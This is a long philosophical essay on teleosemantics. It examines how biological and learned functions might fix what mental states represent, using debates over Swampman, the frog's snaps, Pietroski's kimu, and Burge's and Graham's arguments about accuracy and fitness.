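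In his 2018 theory of representation, Nicholas Shea looks for outcomes that a system reaches robustly, across a range of circumstances and inputs, and asks what has stabilised them. The stabilising process can be natural selection. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and hives that reliably did so gathered more of it. Another is the persistence of the individual system. Earthworms make the soil more suitable for earthworms by burrowing, so a worm's burrowing may help that same worm survive and keep burrowing. The third is learning from feedback, as when people get better at distinguishing two kinds of thing because someone tells them when they are wrong. Whether the training of a machine belongs here depends on how the training works. Shea also lets deliberate design replace a stabilising process, and in those cases we can again get at most the weak reading.

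### Kingsbury's objection

Even if learning is sometimes a form of selection, beliefs may not get their functions from it. Kingsbury tests the most favorable case available, a gardener who learns over five years how to grow tomatoes. She first hypothesizes that a certain variety will thrive in her soil as it is. When the plants do fairly well, she modifies the hypothesis, predicting that they will thrive if she makes the soil more acid, and later adds that they also need nutrients. A rival hypothesis about making the soil less acid dies out after a poor crop.

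This looks like a lineage with variation and selection, but the winning hypothesis leaves no modified descendants. It stays and becomes a belief. The copies might instead be the gardener's successive plantings, or the occasions on which she recalls the hypothesis. Kingsbury allows that this could work, but notes how carefully the example has to be set up to get even that far. Garson's theory would help here, since it allows something to gain a function by persisting as well as by being copied.

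An appeal to selection among rival beliefs would not help with a belief that somebody gets from a book. A person reads the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", accepts it and remembers it. She never had a set of rival beliefs about the French capital from which experience eliminated all but one. She does discard the typeface and the sentence's position on the page, but these are not rival beliefs. A great many human beliefs arise this way.

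A defender might instead say that selection shapes the concepts of Paris, France and a capital, and that the belief they make up gets its function from theirs. Kingsbury replies that it is unclear what gets copied when an infant acquires a concept, and that even if selection does give concepts functions, these do not add up to a function for the belief. For example, if a handle, a cog and a blade from different devices fell together by accident into something that opens cans, the whole would have no function even though each part had one.

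The objection succeeds against the claim that each belief gets its function from its own process of selection. But Kingsbury points out that a belief might get a function from the mechanism that produced it.

### How a new belief can have an old function

Millikan's example is a chameleon. If the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin evolved for camouflage (real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another), its function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than to produce any particular colour. When a chameleon sits on a brown-and-green surface unlike any that a chameleon has sat on before, the general function and the particular surface together determine that the mechanism should produce that surface's pattern.

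The chameleon's pattern has no ancestors, so it has no selection history of its own. It still has the function of hiding this chameleon from predators, because the mechanism that made it has the function of hiding chameleons by producing such patterns. If the mechanism gets the shade wrong, the pattern still has this function but fails to perform it.

In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff says that a product can inherit only those functions that the mechanism performs by first making the product. If the pigment cells also had some other job, the pattern would not inherit that job unless the pattern helped to do it.

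A belief can acquire a function in the same way. No ancestor of the woman at the station believed that the last train had gone, but her ancestors had mechanisms that produced beliefs to fit their circumstances, and this helped them to act successfully. When she sees the blank board, the mechanism's function is to produce the belief that the last train has gone, and that belief inherits any further function the mechanism has. Whether that includes being true is a separate question. Roloff gives a similar account of concepts. When someone first hears of democracy, a mechanism for forming concepts produces one whose function is to gather and store information about democracies, although there was no selection for thinking about democracy.

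Garson objects that the basic theory would be more elegant if it explained these cases without a second class of functions. Roloff answers that derived functions are not an addition to the theory, because saying that this pattern is for hiding the chameleon just redescribes, for one occasion, what the pigment mechanism has always been for. This seems right, and it also explains why a new belief can have a function immediately when a new mutation cannot, since the belief comes from a mechanism that already has one.

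Beliefs that arise in the wrong way pose a harder problem. Roloff says that if a belief had a function only when the mechanism worked exactly as it did in the successful past cases, all beliefs would be true. Millikan therefore requires only that the process approximate to the successful one "in some undefined degree". This is enough for the woman misled by a blank board, but less helpful for stranger cases. For example, nicotine and alcohol release dopamine, which normally strengthens behaviour after a reward, even though no reward has occurred. Garson and Papineau deny that the brain connections strengthened this way have functions derived from the normal learning system. Roloff thinks they do, because dopamine strengthens them in the usual way and only its source is unusual. It is hard to see what would settle this disagreement while the degree is left undefined.

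### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined an accident, usually described as lightning striking a swamp, that assembles particles into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and talks philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. But Swampman's heart has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect theory pumping blood is not its function. His brain states can't inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them, because those mechanisms have no functions either. If representation depends on such functions, Swampman has no beliefs. The same is true of the inhabitants of the fifteen-year-old world that posed a problem for Velleman.

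Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. She compares Swampman to fool's gold, which can deceive even people who understand the word "gold". Her stronger point is that nothing in such a creature could be defective, because nothing determines how any part of it ought to be.

Dretske tried to make the result easier to accept by imagining a whirlwind that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota Tercel. According to Dretske, the copy's fuel gauge does not represent how much fuel is in the tank, because it does not have the function of indicating that. If the needle stuck at "full" in his own car, that would be a fault, but it is hard to say what would make it a fault in the copy. The example shows that two physically identical things can differ in what their parts are for. It is less clear that it carries over to Swampman. An ordinary fuel gauge gets its function from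 the people who made it, so perhaps the copy's gauge seems to lack a function because nobody designed it. Davidson's brain presumably had no designer either, so the lack of one would not distinguish Swampman's brain from his.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* argues that Swampman seems so obviously to have beliefs because something in his brain matches the layout of Davidson's house, and he can use this to get around. A hiker could do the same with a rock that happened to have the right shape. We can therefore assign contents to Swampman's states as a convenience, but this works only while he is getting things right. Suppose a structure in Davidson's brain fits beeches and elms equally badly. Davidson acquired it from elms, so he has false beliefs about elms. Swampman has the same structure but didn't acquire it from anything, so there is no reason to say that he is wrong about one tree and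 not the other.

That seems to be the best argument for the hard line, though it depends on a theory of how the brain builds its models. Consciousness raises a problem for the hard line. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, as many philosophers would expect, then it may seem to him that there is something red in front of him, and this is already a way of representing the world. A teleosemanticist must deny either that a physical duplicate would have the same sensations or that having them involves representing anything. Papineau replies instead that even if Swampman could have thoughts, this would not refute a theory about what thoughts are in the actual world.

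Shea accepts that Swampman has no "task functions" when he first appears. But Swampman's states can begin to acquire them once he has learned from a few mistakes or kept himself alive by what he does. This makes the result less shocking, though Swampman would still believe nothing in his first moments.

### Trying to do without history

Nanay wants a theory on which Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from the start. He also thinks the selected-effect theory is circular. Under that theory, we find a heart's function by looking at what earlier hearts did, so we must already know which things are hearts, and he thinks the most plausible way to tell is by their function. A defender can reply that we can classify hearts by descent, so a deformed heart is a heart because of where it came from. Nanay doubts that any such alternative works.

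His own theory defines functions in terms of possible situations. A trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. More exactly, some fairly close possible situation in which the trait does this and it contributes to fitness must be closer to the actual situation than any in which the trait does this and it doesn't contribute. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness. Ears don't have the function of killing predators by wiggling, although that would help enormously, because the situations in which it happens are too remote.

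For Nanay, how remote is too remote depends on what we are trying to explain. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, notes that this is awkward for anyone who wants to use functions to explain how thoughts can be about things, since an interest in explaining something is itself about something. Nanay applies the theory only to representations that guide action directly, such as those of a cup's position and weight when someone reaches for it. He leaves out beliefs and says he is not sure what function they have.

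Hundertmark's main argument is a dilemma for Nanay and for Timothy Schroeder, who holds that a state gets its function from a system that regulates it, much as the body regulates its temperature. On Schroeder's view, a visual state represents something only if the visual system would change the state when it failed to match that thing. On Nanay's view, something in the brain must be disposed to increase fitness when the state carries the right information. The dilemma concerns whether these dispositions depend on the animal's actual body and surroundings.

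If the functions that give mental states their content depended on present circumstances, anything a blindfolded person visualised or hallucinated would have no content, because her visual system would no longer be correcting its states. Similarly, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects its fitness, would have no representations to guide its movements, though it plainly acts.

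If the dispositions are instead those the system would show under standard conditions, with healthy eyes, working muscles and enough light, we need to know what makes those conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the ones in which everything works as designed, and that for living things design comes from selection. On that answer, the account again depends on history. Millikan raised much the same difficulty with Amos the mouse.

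Someone may yet find an account of standard conditions that leaves history out, so the second half of the dilemma is not a proof. Hundertmark thinks the most promising escape is to rely on what traits of a type do, as Gualtiero Piccinini does when he appeals to their regular contributions to goals such as survival. But that brings back Nanay's question about types. Rosa Cao has tried another way out, which makes functions depend on the forces responsible for selection rather than on past selection itself, since evolution and learning both push a system towards being a certain way. Her account keeps the connection with selection while allowing a function to depend on the present.

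### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat any benefit as a function. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may stop a bullet, but stopping bullets is not its function, because that doesn't explain why the Bible is there. The soldier would have had it in his pocket whether or not anyone had shot at him.

A trait's success rate is also a poor guide to its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, so inferring their function from what they usually do would wrongly rule out fertilisation. A function can explain why a trait persisted even if the trait performs it very rarely, provided the rare successes mattered enough.

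Resemblance is also a poor guide to function. Millikan mentions driftwood shaped like an oar, and scratches left by a glacier that look like the word "green". Anyone who takes these for an oar and a word will soon find faults in them, such as a weak blade or a badly formed letter, but these aren't faults, because neither the driftwood nor the scratches have a function.

A system can also fail because of bad circumstances rather than a malfunction, and the two are easy to confuse. A coffee machine with no coffee in it fails to make coffee, but as Roloff says, it isn't broken. If a working replacement would fail in the same place, the circumstances are usually at fault. The dog that runs to the door when it hears the neighbour's car may have nothing wrong with its ears or brain.

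When a trait has a chain of effects, people tend to pick as its function whichever effect gives the verdict they want. Suppose a dog goes to the door expecting its owner, but the neighbour has come home instead. The expectation failed if its function is to get the dog to the door when its owner is there, but not if its function is only to get the dog to the door. Someone who can switch between these descriptions whenever a case is awkward has not yet found the function.

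## Working out what a state represents from its function

When the neighbour came home, the dog's expectation was false if it represented that the dog's owner was outside, but true if it represented only that a car had stopped nearby. In the second case, the dog was just unlucky that the car wasn't its owner's. Teleosemanticists use functions to choose between such readings, but they disagree about which functions to use. Consumer-based theories start from the mechanism that uses a state to guide behaviour, and producer-based theories start from the mechanism that makes the state.

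### Starting from the consumer

Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported in 1980 that monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau uses these calls to show how to work out a truth condition from a function.

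In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer, and a monkey that hears the call and responds is the consumer. When the consumer hears the eagle call, it looks up. Looking up does a monkey no good in itself, but it helped monkeys survive when an eagle was nearby, because they could then avoid getting caught. This benefit explains why vervets still respond this way, and it depended on an eagle being there. The truth condition of the call is therefore that there is an eagle nearby.

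Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve some end E. Papineau's general rule is that R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In the example, R is the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival and C is the presence of an eagle. The producer's function is to make R when C holds, because this allows the consumer to achieve E.

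Under this rule, the call's meaning doesn't depend on what triggers it. Suppose vervets are so nervous that they mostly give the eagle call when they see fast-moving clouds or low-flying aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up at clouds or aeroplanes never helped monkeys survive. If the call represented whatever caused it, it would mean "eagle or cloud or aeroplane", and a monkey that called at a cloud would not be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because of the "or".

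The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A vervet presumably has brain states that its visual system produces and its motor system uses, and we can work out what these represent in the same way. The account also avoids the regress that would arise if each thought needed another to interpret it, because the consumer interprets the call by looking up, without needing a further thought about what it means.

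Millikan's version of the theory is more specific about what counts as success. Beavers splash the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Suppose a beaver splashes at nothing, and another dives and happens to find a tasty root. The dive helped the beaver, but finding roots doesn't explain why beavers still dive at splashes, so the splash doesn't mean that there are roots below. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consumer must succeed in what Millikan calls the Normal way, the way that explains why such consumers still exist.

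She also holds that each signal belongs to a set, and that a rule links the signals in the set to states of the world. A honeybee's dance varies in length and direction, and other bees fly a distance and direction that depend on it. Their flights have fed the hive when there was nectar at the place the rule assigns to the dance, so the dance represents that there is nectar at that place. The rule also covers dances that no bee has performed before, so these can be true or false too.

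One objection is that this may put too much into the truth condition. A monkey that looks up for an eagle when it hears an alarm call also needs oxygen, but the call surely doesn't mean "there is an eagle, and there is oxygen in the air". A common reply is to count only conditions that are specific to the signal. This excludes the oxygen, which is there whether or not a monkey calls.

### States that both describe and direct

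The eagle call also gets monkeys to look up, which makes it something like an order. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) proposes that some representations are like both lists at once. She names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

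Millikan's clearest example is a hen that calls when she finds food. The call has the function of bringing her chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. But coming to the hen feeds them only if there is food there, so the call also represents that there is. The call is true if there is food, even if the chicks ignore it, and false if there is none, even if they come. Millikan thinks that vervet calls and bee dances probably work like this too.

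On her view, these states are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal and working out what to do, whereas the hen's call leads directly to action.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that Millikan's theory makes every representation both describe and direct. On Millikan's account, a state directs if its function includes getting a consumer to produce some effect. But consumer-based theories define representations as states that a consumer uses in producing its effects, so it seems that no representation could be purely descriptive. One might reply that a state directs only if its function is to produce a particular effect. The hen's call is for bringing chicks to food, but there doesn't seem to be any one thing that a belief is for getting people to do. This reply looks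 promising to the extent that beliefs do differ from the hen's call in this way.

### The formula for beliefs and desires

"Beliefs have no effects to call their own", as Papineau puts it in *Is Representation Rife?*. What someone does because of a belief depends on what she wants. Take Millikan's example of the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Someone who wants to keep dry will go to the closet. Someone who wants to lend a guest an umbrella will send the guest there. So we can't find the truth condition of the belief by asking what one fixed response needs in order to succeed. Papineau's solution is to make the response depend on a desire:

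> The content of belief B is the condition C under which the actions that B prompts, given a desire D, would satisfy D.

The formula must hold for every desire the belief might combine with. If we considered only the desire to keep dry, C could be that the closet contains an umbrella or a raincoat, since a trip to the closet would succeed either way. But a raincoat wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to lend an umbrella. The more uses a belief has, the more exactly the formula fixes its content.

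As with the vervets, the cause of the state doesn't settle what it represents. In Papineau's example, a forgetful person goes to the fridge for ice-cream. Her beliefs about the fridge may usually reflect what used to be in it rather than what is there now. Her belief still represents that there is ice-cream in the fridge now, because that is what would make her trip succeed.

The trip also depends on her other beliefs, such as where she thinks the fridge is. If that belief is false, she may get no ice-cream even though there is some in the fridge. So C guarantees success only if her other beliefs are true, and we seem to need to know what truth is before we can apply the formula. Papineau deals with this in an earlier work, *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), by applying the formula to all her beliefs at once, like a set of simultaneous equations. In each equation, a belief's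 truth condition guarantees success if the other beliefs involved are true. The solution is a set of truth conditions that satisfies every equation.

Even then, she could fail because of something she has no beliefs about, such as a change in gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the formula needs further amendment, though it isn't clear what that should be.

Some beliefs, such as a belief about the distant past, never affect what anyone does. Papineau replies that the formula concerns what would happen if someone acted on the belief. The formula also leaves people free to want the truth for its own sake, since it is an account of what truth is, not of why we should want it.

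### Where desires get their contents

A more serious worry is that the explanation may be circular. The formula explains what makes a belief true in terms of what satisfies a desire. But a desire for ice-cream also represents something, namely getting ice-cream, and we have not explained how. If we say that a desire represents whatever it would lead to if the beliefs behind the action were true, we rely on the notion of true belief that the formula was meant to explain.

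Papineau compares this to trying to solve one equation with two unknowns. When someone walks to the fridge, we could say that she wants ice-cream and believes there is some there, or that she wants soup and believes there is soup there. On both readings, she gets what she wants if her belief is true, so we can't use the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires to decide which is right.

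Papineau answers this by working out the contents of desires first. A desire represents the result it has the function of producing, and it gets this function from natural selection or learning. If her desire has the function of getting ice-cream into her, it is a desire for ice-cream, and we can then use the formula to work out that her belief is about ice-cream too. Others had already tried to explain truth by the success of actions, beginning with Frank Ramsey in 1927. Papineau adds functions to these accounts to remove the second unknown.

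Working out what a desire is for from its function requires it to have one result as its function, but desires tend to have a whole chain of useful results. The desire for sex has helped people to have sex, conceive and have children, and selection would not have favoured it otherwise. Papineau borrows a test from Neander, who asks which failures would show that the trait itself was malfunctioning. If a couple have sex but don't conceive, their desire may still be working properly. So its specific function is to bring about sex, and that is what it is a desire for.

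Some desires don't seem to have any suitable function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Presumably nobody's ancestors did that. Someone may also want sunny weather, which no desire can bring about. Papineau could say that basic desires and beliefs give us concepts, which we can combine into new desires. He explains new beliefs in a similar way, but nobody seems to have worked out this explanation for desires in enough detail.

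### Starting from the producer

Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, as the strip in the thermostat does. Roughly, a state indicates that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the state occurs only when that is so. A state therefore cannot indicate a falsehood, but it can misrepresent the world by failing to indicate what it should.

Dretske saw that some ocean bacteria pose a difficulty for his theory. They contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria then seem to be making a mistake, and they are if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But the magnets do this only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. If that is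 their function, they are working perfectly near the bar magnet too, and there is no mistake.

In 1986, Dretske suggested that a creature represents something more remote than the cues it senses, such as a lack of oxygen, only if it can learn new ways of detecting that thing. If it can, there is no fixed list of cues that its state could represent instead. But this requirement seems to imply that animals can't perceive anything until they have learned to, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it.

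On Neander's theory, a state of the visual system represents red if selection favoured the system for going into that state in response to red things. The theory does not require learning. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to change state. Light from a red apple also causes the state, so Neander needs a reason to say that the state represents the apple's colour and not the light. Her reason is that the system responds to the apple by responding to the light, and not the other way round.

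She offers this only as a theory of perception. It would not work for every thought, because thoughts about future events are not caused by those events.

### A hundred snaps

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Jerry Fodor used this to argue that a state's function doesn't settle what the state represents. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times: 70 at flies, 20 at other edible insects and 10 at thrown pellets. The number of mistakes it makes depends on what the state that triggers the snaps represents.

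| Content of the frog's state | Mistakes | Who favours it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 0 | Neander | The visual system responds to these features |
| Food | 10 | Millikan | Snapping helped frogs when it got them food |
| Fly | 30 | Manolo Martínez | Being a fly explains why the useful features go together |

Neander's reason is that frogs have never been able to see whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured their visual systems for responding to nutrition. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet correctly represents it as small, dark and moving. A frog that went into the same state in response to something large would misrepresent it. Some frogs with brain damage do this, and try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

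Millikan starts with the mechanism that controls the frog's tongue. Its function is to get food, which snapping does only if there is food in front of the frog. So the state represents food, and the frog is wrong about the pellets.

Martínez agrees that selection involved several properties, including how the prey looks and the fact that it is nutritious. But he thinks the state represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. In the usual version of the example, that kind is flies. (If frogs had evolved on as mixed a diet as the one in the table, it might be insects instead.)

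Papineau has changed his mind about the frog. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he argued that a simple state like this has no single content. Catching a fly is useful because the frog then swallows it, swallowing it is useful because it nourishes the frog, and so on. So the state could represent a fly, something to fill the stomach or a source of nutrients. If the frog had desires, it might want to catch flies as such, and that would settle what the state represents. But frogs don't seem to have desires that draw on a common store of information. Separate channels guide their snapping, help them get round obstacles and let them jump away from threats, and brain damage can affect one of these abilities without the others.

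Papineau now thinks that Neander's test also works for systems without desires. If a frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, the system that controls its head and tongue may not be at fault. That system's specific function is just to catch flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. If all 90 insects in the example were flying, Papineau would also count 10 mistakes.

Neander used the same test to support "small dark thing". Papineau thinks she reached this answer because she assumed that nothing in a healthy animal malfunctions just because its surroundings are unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has done everything right. The assumption seems correct about malfunction, but it doesn't follow that the frog has represented the pellet correctly. The woman at the station had nothing wrong with her and was still mistaken about the train. Neander could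 reply that the woman saw the blank board accurately and went wrong only in what she concluded from it, whereas the frog draws no such conclusion.

Her theory also fits the way vision scientists usually explain perception. On their accounts, an animal first represents the visible surfaces of things and only then hidden properties such as being edible. Millikan's theory seems to let the frog skip the first stage.

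Neander further objects that Millikan's method gives contents that are too specific. An infected fly might kill a frog, so perhaps the state means "food that isn't infected". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if it received some sign of whether a fly was infected, and it receives none. In the invented example, 90 of the 100 small dark moving things were food, so a thing's appearance is a fairly good guide to whether it is food, but may be no guide to whether that food is infected. This reply gives the producer a larger role than the simplest consumer-based theories do, and Martínez doubts that the reply works.

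Karl Bergman argues that we need not choose. He thinks it is fine for the frog's state to have no exact content, because this is much like ordinary vagueness and need not affect human beliefs. That seems plausible if human beliefs get more exact contents by combining with many different desires. But if the frog's state has no exact content, we can't say exactly how many of its 100 snaps were mistakes. Watching the frog more closely wouldn't help, since it does the same things on every row of the table.

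### Pietroski's kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which consumer-based theories seem to get the content badly wrong. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures whose only enemies are the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. One kimu is born with a mutation that puts it into a brain state when it sees something red. It enjoys this state, so it climbs a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The snorf are bad at climbing hills, so this kimu survives, and the mutation spreads over some generations.

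On a consumer-based theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way", because going towards red things has helped the kimu only when it took them away from the snorf. Yet it seems obvious that the state represents red, and Pietroski finds the consumer-based reading incredible, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If we planted a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu would go and join them.

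Millikan accepts the result. She points out that a state need not represent its cause. A food's nutritiousness is invisible, so it can't directly cause a tortoise to see anything, but the tortoise may still be able to represent that there is food ahead. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Her defence is weaker, since people often climb hills to see sunrises.

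Papineau replies that we imagine more than the story tells us. When we hear that the kimu can see red, we tend to picture them with eyes like ours, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If they did, their state would have to help with all of these tasks, and it might well do so only when something red was there. But in Pietroski's original story, the state only gets the kimu away from snorf, so it is less strange to say that it represents safety.

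A real animal makes this easier to accept. Artiga describes red-backed salamanders, which look for food less when they detect certain smells in the water. The smells usually come from predators, especially garter snakes. It is natural to say that a salamander's internal state represents that a predator is nearby, although only the smell affects it. But the smell comes from the snakes, whereas the sunrise has nothing to do with the snorf. So someone could accept "predator" for the salamander and still prefer "red" for the kimu, in line with Neander's theory.

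The dispute affects what we should say about a kimu that sees the flag among the snorf and dies. Its state is false if it means "no snorf this way" but true if it means "red".

### Truth conditions without a concept of truth

On either reading, the kimu's state can be true or false even though the kimu has no concept of truth. We found the truth condition by looking at what the state does or what it responds to, without supposing that the kimu could compare its state with the world. The same goes for the frog and the vervets. Consumer-based theories go further and allow a kimu to represent that there are no snorf even if it can't recognise a snorf and has no other thoughts about them.

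Papineau's formula helps explain what the baby believes when she looks for her toy behind a cushion. She wants the toy, and her belief leads her to reach behind the cushion. Reaching there will get her the toy only if it is there, so on this formula she believes that it is there. She has to want the toy, but she doesn't have to know what a belief is or want her beliefs to be true.

On Papineau's rule, whatever mechanism produces the baby's belief has the function of producing it when the toy is there. The belief is true exactly when the toy is there, so the mechanism has the function of producing the belief when it is true, even if nothing in the baby represents truth. The belief's truth condition alone wouldn't give her truth as a goal, since a daydream has a truth condition too.

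## Deciding whether the function is truth or only usefulness

A critic could accept the history Papineau's rule relies on and still deny that the mechanism behind the baby's belief has the function of producing true beliefs. Grasping things helped the baby's ancestors, and a mechanism that made them reach in the right places would have lasted for that reason alone. So perhaps its function is only to produce useful reaching, and the truth of the beliefs is a by-product, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

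Many vision scientists would see little need to choose between truth and usefulness. Stephen Palmer's textbook *Vision Science* (1999) says that, in evolutionary terms, "visual perception is useful only if it is reasonably accurate". If that is right, selection for usefulness has also been selection for accuracy. Burge thinks this confuses two kinds of success, usefulness and accuracy.

### Burge's root mismatch

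In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge says there is a "root mismatch" between error in representing the world and failure of biological function. He understands a biological function as a contribution to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, which is a practical matter. Accuracy is a relation between a state and what the state is about, and it does not help an animal by itself. A rabbit that sees a fox clearly but sits still gets eaten. Running away is what helps, so Burge concludes that the function of a so-called predator detector is to trigger avoidance, not to detect predators.

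Peter Graham's *The Function of Perception* quotes the main passages from Burge, including the remark that "Evolution does not care about veridicality" (truth or accuracy). Burge agrees that accurate perceptions usually help animals and that the structures behind perception evolved by natural selection. But he thinks selection favoured those structures because their results were good enough for survival and reproduction, not because they represented the world accurately.

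Burge gives the example of an animal, such as a rabbit, whose mechanism for avoiding predators goes off far too easily. Most of the time the animal runs from nothing, but each run makes it stronger and more agile, so it is better at escaping when a predator does come. When it runs from nothing, its perception is wrong. But Burge says there is "no biological sense" in which the mechanism has failed, since it has helped the animal to escape predators. If a perception can be wrong while nothing has gone wrong biologically, accuracy can't be its biological function.

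Burge argues against theories he calls deflationary, such as Dretske's. On these theories, for a perception to be accurate is just for it to fulfil a biological function.

### Why the heart is a problem for the argument

Graham has a stake in this, because his account of when perception warrants belief depends on perception having the function of reliably producing true beliefs. He reconstructs the core of Burge's argument roughly like this:

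1. Accuracy does not further fitness in itself.
2. An effect of a trait can be its biological function only if the effect furthers fitness in itself.
3. So accuracy is not a biological function of perception.

Graham accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The only things that seem to further fitness in themselves are feeding, fleeing, fighting, reproducing and perhaps a few others like them. Pumping blood does not, because it helps an animal only if the animal also has blood vessels, lungs and muscles, and lives somewhere with oxygen. So the second premise implies that pumping blood is not the heart's function, and that removing waste is not the kidneys' function. Since these are about the clearest examples of functions, the premise must be false.

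Graham also describes a polar bear's fur, which matches the snow and so lets the bear get close to its prey unnoticed and catch something to eat. The bear benefits from this match rather than from whiteness as such, and some animals that live in dark caves get neither benefit nor harm from their colour. Matching the snow is part of the explanation of how the bear feeds itself, and that is enough to make it a function of the fur. An accurate perception likewise matches the world, which helps an animal find food, recognise mates and keep away from cliffs. Without that accuracy, an otherwise unchanged animal would soon be in trouble.

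One might doubt the comparison because a function is something a trait does, and being accurate doesn't seem to be something a perception does. In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente draws a similar contrast between perception and a chameleon's skin. He says selection favoured the skin's match with its surroundings directly, but favoured perceptions for what they made animals do. This seems a fair point about a single perception. It is less persuasive about the visual system, because producing states that match the world is something it does, just as the chameleon's pigment mechanism produces patterns that match leaves.

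Vicente still thinks that a single state can have accuracy as a biological function. He follows Dretske in suggesting that one process of selection can give a state two functions. If selection preserves a state because it makes an animal flee from sudden changes nearby, the state has the functions of causing flight and indicating sudden changes. It can succeed at either while failing at the other.

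One thing can have several functions, as Graham shows with familiar cases such as the tongue, which helps us to eat and to talk. In Burge's example, the alarm may have the function of giving the animal exercise as well as representing danger. When the animal runs from nothing, the alarm performs the first function and fails at the second. Graham suspects that the exercise distracts us from this failure. If the animal stayed just as fit without the exercise, running from nothing would only waste its time, and we would be much less tempted to say that nothing had gone wrong.

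He also offers the parallel of an imaginary organ that becomes a little healthier each time it produces sperm, and so fertilises more eggs in the long run. On one occasion the sperm fertilise nothing. By Burge's reasoning, neither the organ nor the sperm failed in any biological sense, because what happened contributed to fitness. But the sperm plainly didn't do what sperm are for. Sperm fail so often that we hardly think of it as failure, and the same may be true of an alarm that is usually false.

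### What the reply leaves to Burge

Graham's reply shows that accuracy can be a biological function. Whether it is one in a given animal depends on what accuracy did for that animal's ancestors, and in most visual systems it seems likely to have helped them a great deal.

It doesn't show that accuracy consists in fulfilling a biological function. Graham grants Burge this and supports it with his own example. Over many generations, a species loses the ability to move. It has no predators, takes in food as a plant does and reproduces asexually. Its members still perceive their surroundings accurately, but their perceptions no longer affect anything they do. Graham says these perceptions could be right or wrong even though they have no biological function. A teleosemanticist would have to say that the perceptions stopped representing anything at some point after the animals stopped using them.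 That is about as hard to accept as the claim that Swampman has no beliefs.

It is also unclear whether Burge needs the second premise, and Graham admits that the evidence for ascribing it to him is inconclusive. When Burge says that accuracy is not "in itself" a biological function, he may mean only that being accurate and contributing to fitness are different things. The example of the heart doesn't count against that claim. But nothing follows from the claim about what the baby's belief-forming mechanism is for, because pumping blood also differs from contributing to fitness, and it is still the heart's function. So the argument either depends on a false premise or leaves open whether a belief-forming mechanism has truth as its biological function.

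According to Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, Burge still thinks that accuracy and reliability are natural norms for perception. He thinks these norms follow from what perception is, and apply whether or not the perceiver has any idea of them. So he agrees with Graham that an inaccurate perception is a failure, but disagrees about why.

### Working properly and getting things right

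Selection can favour true states only if something already makes states capable of being true. Several critics think that functions can't do this. On their view, functions can explain why an animal's states track its surroundings and what counts as a failure to track them, but such a failure isn't enough to make a state false.

In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply to a version of this charge from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, and count Burge among the critics who press similar ones. They think the charge assumes that teleosemantics starts with a correlation and adds a function. The number of rings in a tree, for example, is correlated with the tree's age, but nobody thinks the rings could be mistaken about it. The critics suppose that, once a function is added, a state represents a predator if it has the function of being correlated with predators.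 If the correlation failed, the state would be like a loose gauge, and it isn't obvious why we should call it false.

Mann and Pain agree that some theories, including Dretske's, follow this recipe, and leave others to defend them. But Millikan's does not, because in her theory, as with the bee dances, how a signal's producer and consumer evolved together determines what the signal has to match, which can differ from what it correlates with.

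They also point out that the theory allows for signals that are right by accident. Suppose a sick bee's twitching happens to trace out a dance that points to some nectar. The dance is true even though the bee isn't working properly. The woman at the station is the reverse case, since nothing in her was malfunctioning when she wrongly concluded that the train had gone. I think this is the best answer to the charge, because neither case would be possible if truth were the same thing as working properly.

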